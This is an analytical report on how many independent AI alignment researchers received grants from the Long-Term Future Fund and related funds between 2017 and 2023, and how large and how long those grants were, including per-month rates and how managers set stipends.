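# Number, size and duration of grants to individual alignment researchers

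## Who counts as an independent alignment researcher, and where the figures come from

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers and users intend, and how to tell when a system pursues something else. It includes mathematical work on agents and goals, as well as interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute. People usually do this work for an employer, such as an AI company, a university or a nonprofit. An independent alignment researcher instead lives on a grant that covers some months of work on a project no employer directs.

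A few small philanthropic funds have made grants to individual alignment researchers since 2017. For example, EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists a $35,000 grant for John Wentworth's independent research on the natural abstraction hypothesis, an empirical claim relevant to alignment.

Some people work independently because jobs are scarce. *April 2023*, a payout report (a fund's published list of grants, sometimes with reasons) by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), describes an application from Joseph Bloom, who wanted to continue his interpretability research. The evaluator, Thomas Larsen, thought that people generally get more done inside an organisation and encouraged Bloom to apply to several. But he also thought that Bloom would probably not get any of those jobs because competition was so stiff, and that $50,000 for independent work was therefore a good use of money. Other people have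 their own research direction. Oliver Habryka disagreed quite strongly with the direction Alexander Turner had chosen, but recommended $220,000 for a year of his work because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected. Others are changing careers. Brian Porter received $60,000 to spend a year moving from academic philosophy to alignment.

Caleb Parikh, then the director of EA Funds, says the grants don't come with health insurance, an office, operations support or the security of full-time employment, though he expects grantees to work full-time. A common rule of thumb among his fund managers, especially for people without a track record, was to offer roughly 70% of what the person would earn for similar work in industry. Habryka adds that self-employed people need 20 to 40% more than employees because they pay for their own insurance and payroll taxes. A one-year grant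 of $96,000 is therefore worth much less to the researcher than a $96,000 salary.

### The four funds

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. Individual donors and larger funders funded it, and a small group of fund managers, most of whom worked mainly on research or running organisations, chose the grants. The LTFF published payout reports and, later, entries in a public database. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. Those totals include grants for biosecurity, forecasting and many other areas besides alignment.

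The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" in *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*. It runs the applications and evaluations, and donors then decide where to give. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For each round, SFF picks recommenders, who assign values to the applications, and software converts those values into amounts by a method called the S-Process. SFF publishes a table of recipients and amounts for each round.

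Lightspeed Grants was a faster offshoot of SFF. According to Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023), Tallinn was the primary funder, the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure ran the program, and about five evaluators judged the applications. Individuals could apply without a charity behind them. SFF's table for the second half of 2023 lists the grant amounts, mostly beside a surname and a two- or three-word description.

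Manifund is a website where people post proposals and donors fund them publicly. Many of its grants come from regrantors, people who receive a budget from a donor or the platform and decide how to spend it. Each project's page shows the proposal, the amounts given and usually the regrantor's reasons.

### The counting rule

The narrow count includes grants to one person for technical alignment research if at least part of the money pays for that person's time and no company, university or nonprofit employs them for the work. The broad count adds upskilling grants (money to learn the skills for alignment research, whether or not research follows), grants shared by teams of two to five people, and grants for research on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company policies around AI. Both counts exclude grants that cover only a laptop, a conference, a course fee or computing time,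 because those grants don't pay for anyone's time.

The funds summarize each grant in one line, so classifying them takes some judgment. This report counts technical AI safety research as alignment research because grantmakers use "AI safety" and "alignment" almost interchangeably. Many grants pay for both study and research. A grant is in the narrow count if its summary names a research question, and only in the broad count if the summary names just a career change or a course of study. The narrow count therefore includes Zhengbo Xiang's 18-month grant for a research agenda on corrigibility (designing systems that accept correction), but not Dan Valentine's 12-month grant to move into technical alignment research. The distinction is not always clear, and another reader would classify some grants differently.

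Four terms need fixing:

- The *stipend* is the part of a grant that pays for the researcher's time and living costs, as distinct from compute, travel or equipment. Funds seldom separate it: Darryl Wright's $150,000 covered a year's stipend, travel and equipment in one sum.
- The *term* is the number of months that the grant should cover.
- The *monthly rate* is the amount of the grant divided by its term. The funds do not list monthly rates, so each one is arithmetic on published figures. Wentworth's later LTFF grant, $180,000 for a year, gives $15,000 a month. Wright's gives $12,500, some of which was not pay.
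- A *researcher-year* is twelve months of one person's funded time. Two people with six months each make one researcher-year.

Part-time work counts at its stated fraction, or at one half if the fund discloses only that it is part-time. A grant without a stated term, such as Charlie Steiner's $50,000 for research on value learning, counts toward the number of people and the total money but not toward monthly rates. Any estimate of its researcher-years is a guess and should be labeled as one. Each grant counts toward the year in which the fund approved it, because the funds rarely publish start dates. A two-year grant approved in April 2023 therefore counts entirely toward 2023, although the work runs into 2025.

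An invented list shows how much the unit matters. Suppose that a fund makes these four grants in one year, all for technical alignment research:

| Grant | Who receives it | Term | Amount | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person A, full-time | 6 months | $40,000 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Person A again, full-time | 6 months | $40,000 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Person B, half-time | 12 months | $36,000 | 0.5 |
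| 4 | Persons C, D and E as a team, full-time | 4 months | $60,000 | 1.0 |

The fund has made four grants, to five people, for 2.5 researcher-years of work. The total of $176,000 averages $44,000 per grant, $35,200 per person or $70,400 per researcher-year. Only the last figure is comparable to an annual salary. The narrow count excludes the team, leaving three grants to two people for 1.5 researcher-years, at about $77,300 per researcher-year. Someone who read "four grants, average $44,000" as four researchers earning $44,000 a year would undercount the people and far underestimate their pay.

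### Hard cases

Doctoral students are the largest group of unclear cases. Ondrej Bajgar received $11,579 towards two years of an AI safety doctorate at Oxford, or about $480 a month, which is too little to live on. Both counts exclude this grant because it topped up work that a university hosts and supervises. Daniel Herrmann's $64,000 is harder to classify because it freed him from teaching during a doctorate on embedded agency (the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about), and so paid for research time as a stipend does. It is still excluded because the research was part of his doctorate. The $31,500 with which the LTFF supplemented Turner's fellowship at CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, is excluded under the same rule.

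The count includes fellowship graduates. SERI MATS was then an eight-week programme that paired new alignment researchers with mentors, and many of its alumni sought LTFF funding afterwards. Nicky Pochinkov received $50,000 and Jeremy Gillen $40,000, each for six more months on work begun there. As far as the summaries show, no institution employed them during those months, and continued advice from a mentor does not count as employment. The count excludes the $316,000 grant that paid for the programme itself, although the fund's table lists it under one person's name, Victor Warlop.

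Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 for two years of work on her learning-theoretic approach to alignment. The grant covers half of her stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, pays the rest, so on a strict reading of the definition she may not be independent. It seems more accurate to count her as one person and the grant as one researcher-year, since the fund paid for half of the two years. Dividing the grant by 24 months gives $4,167 a month, half of Bloom's $8,333, but the two rates are the same once MIRI's share is included.

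The figures exclude grants whose stated purpose is to start an organisation. Jeffrey Ladish's $98,000 grant covered a six-month stipend and operating costs for what became Palisade Research, and Jessica Rumbelow's $195,000 grant was a year of seed funding for Leap Laboratories, an interpretability organisation. Both were arguably independent researchers when the fund approved their grants, but the money was meant for building organisations, and the published entries don't separate their own pay from the rest.

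### Where the published figures go wrong

The most common mistake is to count grants as people. Bergal and colleagues give 327 as both the number of grantees and the number of grants paid out, but their table lists Logan Smith twice, with $40,000 grants in January and September 2022. Turner or his team received five grants between 2020 and 2023. Counting grants can also undercount people. A $72,560 grant in January 2023 lists only Lucius Bushnaq, but its summary shows that it paid two people. A count of grants also doesn't show who stays in the work unless each grant is linked to the people it paid. A total alone therefore can't confirm or refute one reader's remark in *Long-Term Future Fund*, a public question session with the fund's managers, that there seemed to be little renewed funding for independent individuals.

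The figures also depend on whether a source counts the amount approved or the amount paid. For January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million, and the top of the same report gives a third total, $12.6 million. Turner's $220,000 was among the grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid. It is unclear whether the database lists recommended or paid amounts. Its launch post, *EA Funds has a public grants database*, promises the payout amount for each public grant, but the front page of EA Funds' *Grants Database* describes a list of grants "recommended". SFF gives amounts "meant to be granted".

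The same grant can be listed with two amounts. The LTFF supported a gathering for winners of a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows), and the report lists it once as $54,543 to the Alignment Research Center and once as $72,000 under Kyle Scott's name. A reader who matched entries by name would count two events. Amounts in SFF's table can also be counted twice. Its Lightspeed column lists "Thibodeau Alignment Research" at $88,000 with $71,000 in brackets, but the $88,000 includes the $71,000, which is the first instalment. In other columns, brackets mark an earlier grant, which replaces the main figure if it is larger.

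Public records leave out some grants and the names of some grantees. An anonymous grant is listed with a summary and an amount but no name, so it can be counted, but two such grants might have gone to the same person. An unpublished grant is not listed at all, and 52 LTFF grantees asked for this between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund had made public reports optional because some people were not applying for fear of them. In the comments under *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, a member of the fund's team explains that an applicant may, for example, worry about future job prospects or want money for mental health support. Several donors objected that they could no longer check where their money went. The team replied that the vast majority of projects do not opt out and that it refers private grants to private funders. If so, some researchers whom the LTFF found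 and vetted never appear in its accounts.

The surviving entries have also become less detailed. EA Funds moved from written reports to the database because the reports took too much of its managers' time. The launch post lists four fields (fund, project summary, grantee and amount), so a grant's duration appears only if the summary mentions it. SFF's table gives no duration for Lightspeed's grants and lists the purpose of most of those to individuals as "TBD".

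Legal requirements also make individuals harder to identify in SFF's records. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) cannot recommend money to an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the grant on the researcher's behalf. An older form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, likewise required charity status or a host that had it. A researcher's grant can therefore appear in the table under the name of a charity or a project.

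One researcher may also draw on two funds. In March 2023 the LTFF granted Nicholas Kees Dupuis $120,000 for twelve months of work on making language models useful for alignment research. Later that year the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $87,000 from Lightspeed for "Dupuis Cyborg Cognition". The surname and subject match, so this is very probably the same person, but the table doesn't give first names or dates of work. The second sum might have extended the first grant or overlapped with it. Habryka had told one applicant that it was reasonable to apply to both funds and cancel one application if the other succeeded, so applicants may not have taken up every recommended grant.

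Finally, the funds give money to each other, so adding up their totals would count some dollars twice or even three times. Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. SFF's table for late 2023 lists the LTFF as receiving $197,659 through Lightspeed and $564,000 through SFF's own round. The $21.29 million that SFF announced for that round already included Lightspeed's $9.62 million. Chen, the founder of Manifund, applied to Lightspeed for money that his regrantors would then hand on. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's managers planned to send most of its remaining balance through a new platform when it closed. Counting money only when it reaches a researcher, under the name of the fund that made that last grant, avoids the double counting.

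## 2017 to 2021: the first grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

The earliest LTFF money on record went to organisations. In the summer of 2018, the LTFF and a sister fund gave five organisations a total of $917,000. The amounts listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2018* (2018) roughly follow the number of staff at each.

Five managers, including Habryka, chose the next round of grants, which totaled only $95,500. *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018) describes the round as a mix of newer and more established projects. Some of the money went to small projects, such as a summer school on AI safety and a website for forecasters. The largest grant, $40,000, supported alignment research at MIRI, but no individual received money to do such research. The managers had a short deadline and left promising applications unevaluated. More than 50 small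 projects had applied, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) estimates that funding the worthwhile ones would take about $250,000. The managers guessed that a similar batch would arrive every three months, enough to absorb about $800,000 a year.

The first grants in the narrow count came in the spring of 2019. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications had closed, so the managers reopened them for two weeks and made 21 grants worth $875,150. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), 18 of these went to individuals. Three of those individuals, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, were independent alignment researchers, and each received $30,000. All three did what the fund called deconfusion research, which tries to make vague concepts precise. Srinivasan, for example, wanted to be able to prove what a given AI system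 can and cannot represent internally.

Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended all three, wrote that their directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. He mentioned that he and Srinivasan had founded a company together. He didn't say why the amount was $30,000 or how many months it should last.

Three other people in the round got exactly $30,000: Turner, then a doctoral student; Tegan McCaslin, who studied AI forecasting and strategy; and Eli Tyre, who ran community projects. Because their work was so different, it seems unlikely that anyone calculated this round number from months of living costs. The grant came to $5,000 a month if it was meant to last six months, or $2,500 a month if it was meant to last a year. Habryka wrote that he would look much harder at McCaslin's research if she asked for more money "in 6 months", which hints that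 her grant was meant to last six months.

### The count by year

The table uses the narrow count, which excludes doctoral students, upskilling grants and teams. The counts, the medians and the totals across several reports were calculated from published figures.

| Year | All LTFF grants | One-person alignment grants | Amounts | Stated terms | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | report missing from this count |
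| 2018 | $95,500 in November, plus a share of the $917,000 in July | 0 | none | none | split of the July money between the two funds |
| 2019 | $1,756,847 in 49 grants | at least 6 | five of $30,000, one of $10,000 | missing for the three in April; not recorded here for the three in November | August grants not counted |
| 2020 | about $1.4 million | at least 1 | not recorded here | not recorded here | three rounds, none counted in full |
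| 2021 | $4,714,841 in 79 grants | 11 | $2,491 to $90,000, median $33,000 | 3, 6, 8 and 12 months; missing for the other seven | two unpublished grants |

The November 2019 figure counts three grants from the list in Habryka (2019): $30,000 each to Wentworth and Daniel Demski, and $10,000 to Joe Collman. Vojtěch Kovařík's $43,000 grant from the same list may also count, and so may a grant from the August round, which totaled $415,697 to 13 grantees according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019). Longterm Wiki, which copies entries from the EA Funds database, lists $20,000 to Alexander Siegenfeld for research on complex systems "to inform AI safety research" and dates the grant to July.

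The 2020 figure is so low mainly because the count is incomplete. Collman, who received a second grant in September, is the only certain case. For the spring round, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) reports 13 grants worth over $488,000, several of them to organisations such as 80,000 Hours and MIRI. Tushant Jha's $40,000 was partly for alignment and partly for a career change, so it belongs in the broad count. For the autumn round, the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists up to $505,000 in promised grants, after three times as many applications as in the previous round. These rounds may well include a handful of alignment researchers, but a large number is unlikely because the year's total was $1.4 million, less than in 2019.

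The figure for 2021 is much more certain. The 11 grants went to at most ten people, because Shimi appears twice. They add up to $398,564, or about 8% of the total the fund reported for the year. Two were very small: $3,273 to David Reber and $2,491 to Marc-Everin Carauleanu.

Only four of the 11 grants have a stated term, so any total of researcher time for the year is a guess. Those four cover 29 months, or 2.4 researcher-years. If the other seven paid monthly rates within the range of those four, the LTFF funded a total of 3.5 to 7 researcher-years of independent alignment research in 2021.

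These figures exclude some borderline cases. Turner's three grants of $30,000 between 2019 and 2021 are left out because he was doing a doctorate, Nick Hay's $150,000 because he was a visiting scholar at CHAI, and Benedikt Hoeltgen's $19,020 because he worked in a research group at Oxford. Counting Hay as independent would raise the 2021 total by more than a third. The broad count, which treats AI strategy as part of governance, adds at least seven grants over the whole period, three of them to McCaslin.

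### What individual researchers received

Adam Shimi applied for a grant to do a year of independent alignment research just after finishing a doctorate in distributed computing. He planned to write introductions to other people's work and to formalise goal-directedness, roughly what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Adam Gleave, a fund manager and doctoral student in AI safety, evaluated the application. He wrote in the May 2021 report from EA Funds that he applies "a fairly high bar" to long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi met that bar because he had research experience, Evan Hubinger of MIRI was mentoring him for about an hour a week, and he wanted a job at an organisation but was struggling to find one during the pandemic.

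These are reasons for funding the year, but Gleave didn't explain why the grant was $60,000, or $5,000 a month. By December Shimi had told the fund that he was short of money, and *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) lists another $17,355 for him. If that covered the same twelve months, his funding rose to about $6,450 a month.

Wentworth's $35,000 grant from spring 2021 has no stated term. He applied to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, and four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Hubinger, who was also a guest manager of the fund, said he would have supported Wentworth even without liking the project, because researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure". The December grant was closer to tenure, giving Wentworth $50,000 for six months of general research with no particular project. That is $8,333 a month, two-thirds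 more than Shimi's original rate. Hubinger again wrote about Wentworth and his experience but did not discuss the amount.

The December grant also shouldn't count as LTFF money, although it comes first among the round's highlights. The managers worried that "general research" might include work that a charity can't fund, so they recommended the grant to a private funder, who paid it. The table therefore omits it.

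The other 2021 grants with a stated length paid very different monthly rates. An anonymous researcher with "a strong track record in AI alignment" got $90,000 for six months, or $15,000 a month, and the published reason is one sentence long. An applicant using the pseudonym Gurkenglas got $14,125 for three months of work on an interpretability tool, or about $4,700 a month. James Bernardi, a machine learning engineer, got $28,320 for eight months of work with a doctoral student at Oxford (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*), or $3,540 a month, less than a quarter of the highest rate. Experience probably explains some of the gap. The cost of living and the amount each person asked for may explain more, but the write-ups seldom mention those two factors.

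Two of the larger grants that summer have no term. Alex Flint received $80,000 for research on optimisation, knowledge and agency, and Habryka thought Flint's work was among the best by independent researchers. Collman received $35,000, his third grant, to study how AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems. Gleave hesitated over Collman's grant because he would usually want more finished research after several years of funding, though he thought Collman had found a real problem with AI safety via debate (a proposal in which AI systems argue and a human judges). He planned to give concrete output more weight at the next renewal.

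### What the managers said about pay and duration

Gleave came closest in these years to setting out a theory of pay, though he was writing about doctoral students. He reasoned that a student on about $21,000 a year could use an extra $20,000 a year to free up 2 to 8 hours a week for additional work, for example by paying for a cleaner. That works out to $50 to $200 per extra hour. He would be very excited to buy an hour of a median junior AI safety researcher's time for $50, would still weakly favour it at $100 and would lean against it at $200. For a particular person, his valuation could be four times higher or lower.

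Nobody at the fund seems to have applied this scale to full-time grants. At 2,000 working hours a year, $50 an hour is $100,000 a year. Shimi's original grant works out at $30 an hour, Wentworth's December grant at $50 and the anonymous $90,000 grant at $90. So most of the independent researchers with a stated term cost less per hour than the rate at which Gleave would have been very excited to buy time. The comparison is rough, since he was pricing extra hours from people who already had a stipend and a supervisor, but it suggests that the usual amounts were well below what at least one manager thought the work was worth. The rule of paying about 70% of an industry salary doesn't appear in the alignment write-ups of 2021.

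In 2019, Habryka had considered the question from the researcher's side. He wrote that salaries in the field were low because money had been scarce for years, so people who lost or left a job had little saved and had to seek short-term income. He wanted McCaslin to have enough money to work alone for a while and try out at different organisations. On this view, a grant only has to support a researcher until the next job.

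By 2021 McCaslin was on her third grant, which was for $80,401. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the fund, supported the grant but wasn't sure that working alone was best for her. He wrote that long-term independent researchers can drift away from what their field needs, get too little feedback and struggle to get their work read. He suggested sharing more unfinished work, but didn't propose a limit on how long the fund should support someone.

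The committee used another way to handle doubts about a long grant period in one grant outside alignment. Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 for a year of research into productivity and physical safety. The committee offered him half at once and the other half after six months, if his progress report was satisfactory.

In April 2019 the fund had a minimum grant of $10,000. A commenter on *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) pointed out that this would push people to ask for more than they needed. Habryka replied that, by his rough estimate, each grant cost the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that handled the payments, about $2,000 in staff time. Another commenter answered that a $5,000 grant could still be worth far more than the $7,000 it would cost in total, and that managers could take the overhead into account for each grant. The arithmetic seems right to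 me. The fund had evidently dropped the minimum by 2021, when it paid Carauleanu $2,491.

Another reader worried that if knowing a grantmaker helps, researchers have a reason to live near grantmakers in expensive cities, even though independent research "could in theory be done from anywhere". This reader believed that at least three of the managers lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka answered that he was the only one who lived there full-time and that the fund had picked its managers for their separate networks. He accepted that referrals from people the managers trusted mattered a good deal. He said that checking a stranger properly took at least 5 extra hours and often 10, and that the round had drawn nearly 100 applications for five managers, most of whom had other full-time jobs. His reply addressed the concern about geography better than the concern about connections. Habryka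 had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he wrote up, but someone on the team had at least an indirect connection to most of them.

### Long reasons and missing terms

In 2019 the fund worked in separate rounds, making a few dozen grants a year and sometimes giving a page or more of reasons for a single grant. These write-ups are very useful for counting people. For example, the one-line summary of David Manheim's $80,000 grant in 2021 reads like one person's research project, and only the long write-up shows that he was applying on behalf of a group. The write-ups also show who was a student and who had a mentor, and they helped outsiders follow up on the grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked into the early grantees using public information, partly to see how much he could find out without contacting them.

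The long write-ups mostly omit the number of months a grant covered. Many of the short entries from December 2021 begin with a phrase such as "6-month salary", which makes the monthly rate easy to calculate, but some give almost no information about the person or the work. The early records are therefore better for deciding who was an independent alignment researcher, and the later ones are better for working out what a researcher earned.

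Some readers had expected the fund to stop publishing long explanations of its grants. In the comments on the April 2019 grants in *Long-Term Future Fund*, one warned that harsh questions about all 14 of Habryka's write-ups would discourage him from writing more. Habryka replied that he was quite happy with the reception. He later attributed the short entries of November 2019 to other commitments, and in *April 2020* he added that he was cutting back his work for the fund because he had become less excited about what it could add. At the end of 2021, Bergal and colleagues said they were writing less because the number of grants was growing and the managers had limited time.

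Two changes in 2021 also affect the count. The fund replaced its rounds with rolling applications, so each report now covered several months of approvals, and it let grantees opt out of public reports. Two grantees opted out of the December report, which lists 32 grants adding up to $1,775,102 but gives a total of $2,081,577. If the two unpublished grants account for the difference, they were worth at least $306,000 together, more than twice the total of the three one-person alignment grants that the LTFF itself funded in that report.

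## January 2022 to April 2023: the Long-Term Future Fund's busiest period

The LTFF made 79 grants in 2021 and 327 from January 2022 to April 2023. Bergal and colleagues report $13.0 million in recommended grants and $12.16 million in payments for those 16 months. The success rate was 50% excluding desk rejections, which are applications a manager turned down without a full evaluation, and 37.4% including them. With 327 grants, these rates imply about 870 decisions, of which about 220 were desk rejections.

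The fund averaged 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), written as she prepared to step down as chair, reports that the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants. Applications grew about fourfold and grants nearly eightfold, and the share of applications funded rose from about one in six to three in ten.

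Bergal thinks that rolling applications and optional public reports brought in good projects that other funders didn't see. That may explain the extra applications, but it doesn't obviously explain why a larger share of them succeeded. The simplest explanation is that the fund had more to spend, about $9.1 million in those twelve months against $1.3 million in 2020. Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a guide for people who wanted to live on grants as he did, says that the fund complained of having too few good projects to spend its money on.

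The fund's staff did not grow nearly as fast. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Parikh, and the LTFF's managers generally worked on the fund for 3 to 10 hours a week. For most applications, one manager evaluated the proposal and Bergal gave a second opinion. The median reply took 29 days. Bergal describes a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

This shortage of time probably affected who got the money. In a comment on Bergal's post, a former manager writes that people the managers already knew were much more likely to get funding, because busy managers relied on their own networks. The commenter also says that new organisations with large budgets took especially long to evaluate, which made the fund more likely to support individuals. If that is right, the fund made so many individual grants in this period partly because they were easier for a part-time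 committee to evaluate, so the number is weaker evidence that the managers thought individuals were the best use of the money.

### How many alignment researchers the fund paid

The fund's public table for the period has 261 rows. Subtracting the 52 grantees who asked not to appear from the total of 327 leaves 275, so about 14 public grants are missing from the table. Ladish's $98,000 grant is one of them, since it has a long write-up but no row. Turner's $31,500 fellowship supplement from 2022 seems to be another.

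The narrow count includes 66 of the 261 rows. These grants total $2.84 million, about 22% of everything the fund recommended, and went to at most 63 people, because Max Kaufmann appears three times and Logan Smith twice. The fund approved 47 of them ($2.06 million, to at most 45 people) in 2022 and 19 ($0.78 million) in the first four months of 2023. In 2021, the narrow count was 11 grants to at most ten people, for about 8% of the money.

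All the figures in the next table are arithmetic on the fund's published rows.

| Kind of grant | Grants | Amount | Grants with a stated term | Researcher-years in those grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, technical research (narrow count) | 66 | $2,844,074 | 43 | 27.6 |
| One person, upskilling | 36 | $932,246 | 22 | 11.6 |
| Teams of two to five, technical research | 6 | $532,793 | 4 | 4.2 |
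| AI governance research | 11 | $202,450 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Broad count | 119 | $4,511,563 | 76 | about 45 |

The broad count covers about 125 people and a little over a third of the money recommended. The rest was for organisations, events, courses, doctoral students, biosecurity and many smaller causes.

Some grants could reasonably be classified differently. Those to Porter, Arun Jose, Charlie Griffin and Kane Nicholson are only in the broad count because their summaries mix study with research and don't name a topic. Including them in the narrow count would add 2.5 researcher-years. Both counts exclude two anonymous grants for safety projects, one in an academic lab and one with an AI research organisation, because an institution hosted the work. They exclude Alan Chan's grant for a research visit to an academic for the same reason. The largest uncertain case is John Burden's grant of $209,501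 for two years of technical safety research. It is in the narrow count because his summary mentions no employer, but if a university employed him at the time, that count should be two researcher-years lower.

The row for Marius Hobbhahn's $30,103 grant has only the summary "Research on AI safety", which suggests an ordinary independent researcher and gives no term. ARM Fund's *Grants*, a list from a fund that the same managers launched in December 2023 to work only on AI risks, describes the same $30,103 as a nine-month stipend for independent research alongside his PhD. Both counts exclude him because he was a doctoral student. There may well be other doctoral students whose rows don't mention their studies.

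Most of the grants without a stated term date from early 2022. The narrow count includes 15 grants from January to May of that year, and only Wright's has a stated term. From June onwards, 42 of 51 have one. The 23 grants without a term total $588,105. At $4,000 to $8,000 a month, which covers the middle half of the grants with known rates, that money would pay for 6 to 12 researcher-years. The narrow count would then total between 34 and 40 researcher-years, though the part for grants without terms is a guess.

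Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, stayed out of the public record. Their grants averaged about $27,000, compared with about $42,000 for public grants, so many of them were probably small. If a quarter of them were one-person alignment grants, as in the public table, the narrow count would rise by 13. No public information shows whether the proportion was similar.

### Terms and monthly rates

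Of the 43 narrow-count grants with a stated term, 16 were for six months and 10 were for a year. The shortest, Liam Carroll's, paid for six weeks of writing about singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. The longest, Burden's and Kosoy's, were for two years. The median term was six months, the median amount was $32,000 and the median monthly rate was about $5,300.

| Monthly rate | Grants | An example |
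|---|---|---|
| under $2,000 | 6 | Iván Godoy, $6,000 for 6 months |
| $2,000 to $3,999 | 3 | Hoagy Cunningham, $20,000 for 6 months |
| $4,000 to $5,999 | 13 | Tamsin Leake, $30,000 for 6 months |
| $6,000 to $7,999 | 8 | Samuel Brown, $47,074 for 6 months |
| $8,000 to $9,999 | 8 | Garrett Baker, $96,000 for 12 months |
| $10,000 and over | 5 | Gergely Szucs, $70,000 for 6 months |

The lowest rate was $637 a month, for an anonymous grantee who received $7,645 for a year of research on the assumptions behind alignment work. Few people could live on that, so it was probably part-time work or a supplement to other income, though it isn't clear from the summary which. Godoy received $1,000 a month for full-time work. He planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires, and a low cost of living there may partly explain his low rate. Turner had the highest rate, at $18,333 a month.

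The 43 grants cost an average of about $82,000 per researcher-year. A few large grants pull this average up, and twelve months at the median rate would cost $64,000. Both figures include some compute, travel and equipment, so pay was somewhat lower.

The 22 upskilling grants with a stated term have a median of about $3,400 a month, roughly two-thirds of the median for research grants, and their rates vary just as widely. Amrita Nair received $1,000 for three months of study in July 2022. Simon Skade received $35,625 for three months of independent study of the alignment problem, or $11,875 a month, a higher rate than 40 of the 43 research grants. An anonymous applicant received $65,000 to spend six months on a published curriculum and a project. These rates are easier to explain if the fund paid according to what each person could have earned elsewhere, which was roughly its stated policy,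 than if it paid according to how much research it expected.

### How the managers set a stipend

Parikh describes the procedure in an appendix to the report, which the fund's lawyers had asked for. The manager who evaluates an application first estimates what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they plan to live, and compares the amount requested with 70% of that salary. If the two are close, the applicant gets what they asked for. If they are far apart, the manager considers changing the amount, taking into account the applicant's track record and other circumstances. The chair of the fund and the director of EA Funds review the result. Parikh adds that managers are more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

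A hypothetical machine learning engineer would earn $150,000 a year in her city and wants six months to do alignment research. Seventy percent of her salary is $105,000 a year, so the reference amount for six months is $52,500, or $8,750 a month. If she asks for $50,000, she will probably get it. If she asks for $75,000, her full industry salary, the manager will probably try to bring it down towards $52,500, unless her earlier research is strong enough to justify more. If she asks for $25,000, the manager could offer more, but she might get only what she asked for.

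Habryka used nearly the same rule, "industry stipend minus 30%". He wanted a standard that applicants could work out for themselves, without a long negotiation. He also wanted to pay enough that talented people wouldn't all go into industry, but not so much that the grants attracted people who mainly wanted money and little supervision.

His other principle, that self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more, changes the example considerably. If the engineer receives $52,500 and has to cover her own insurance, payroll taxes and administration, it is worth about as much as $37,500 to $43,750 from an employer, or 50 to 58% of her industry salary. If the manager instead adds the 20 to 40% on top of the 70%, she receives $63,000 to $73,500, or 84 to 98% of her industry salary. Habryka cites both principles as reasons for Turner's stipend but doesn't show how he combined them, and the premium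 doesn't appear in Parikh's steps. So "70% of industry pay" could describe quite different offers, depending on the manager.

Under the 70% rule, a researcher on the median rate of $64,000 a year would have had an industry salary of about $91,000. That seems low for a group in which, according to Parikh, many could easily get jobs in big tech or finance. Location probably explains part of the gap. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which Linchuan Zhang and Parikh wrote for donors in August 2023, describes fictional grants made by blending real applications. They include a year's stipend of $55,000 for a computer science PhD in a cheap area and one of $120,000 for a machine learning PhD. Many of the real grantees were also at the start of their careers. But some people surely asked for less than the rule would have allowed, and since managers seldom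 raised a request, those people received only what they asked for.

Jay Bailey writes in *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* that he spent days deciding how much to ask for. He was a software engineer with three and a half years of experience and almost no background in machine learning. He gave the fund three figures, 50%, 75% and 100% of what he was earning as a contractor, and said that he didn't expect the highest and wasn't sure he would accept the lowest. The fund chose 75% and added money for tutoring and computing. He published his whole application, including the amounts, because seeing other people's applications would have made his own much easier to write.

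The fund's table lists Bailey's grant as $79,120 for "work in ML for AI Safety", with no term. Bailey says it was for six months of study, or about $13,200 a month including tutoring and compute. A six-month grant need not cover six consecutive months, however. Partway through, Bailey joined SERI MATS, which paid its own stipend. To avoid being paid twice for the same weeks, he planned to make up six to eight weeks of study afterwards or return the money.

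### The case for the amounts

Parikh acknowledges that some of the grants look large next to pay in much of the nonprofit sector. His main argument is that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, and that lower offers would push some into industry, where he expects their work to do less good. He also points out that part of a grant often covers working expenses.

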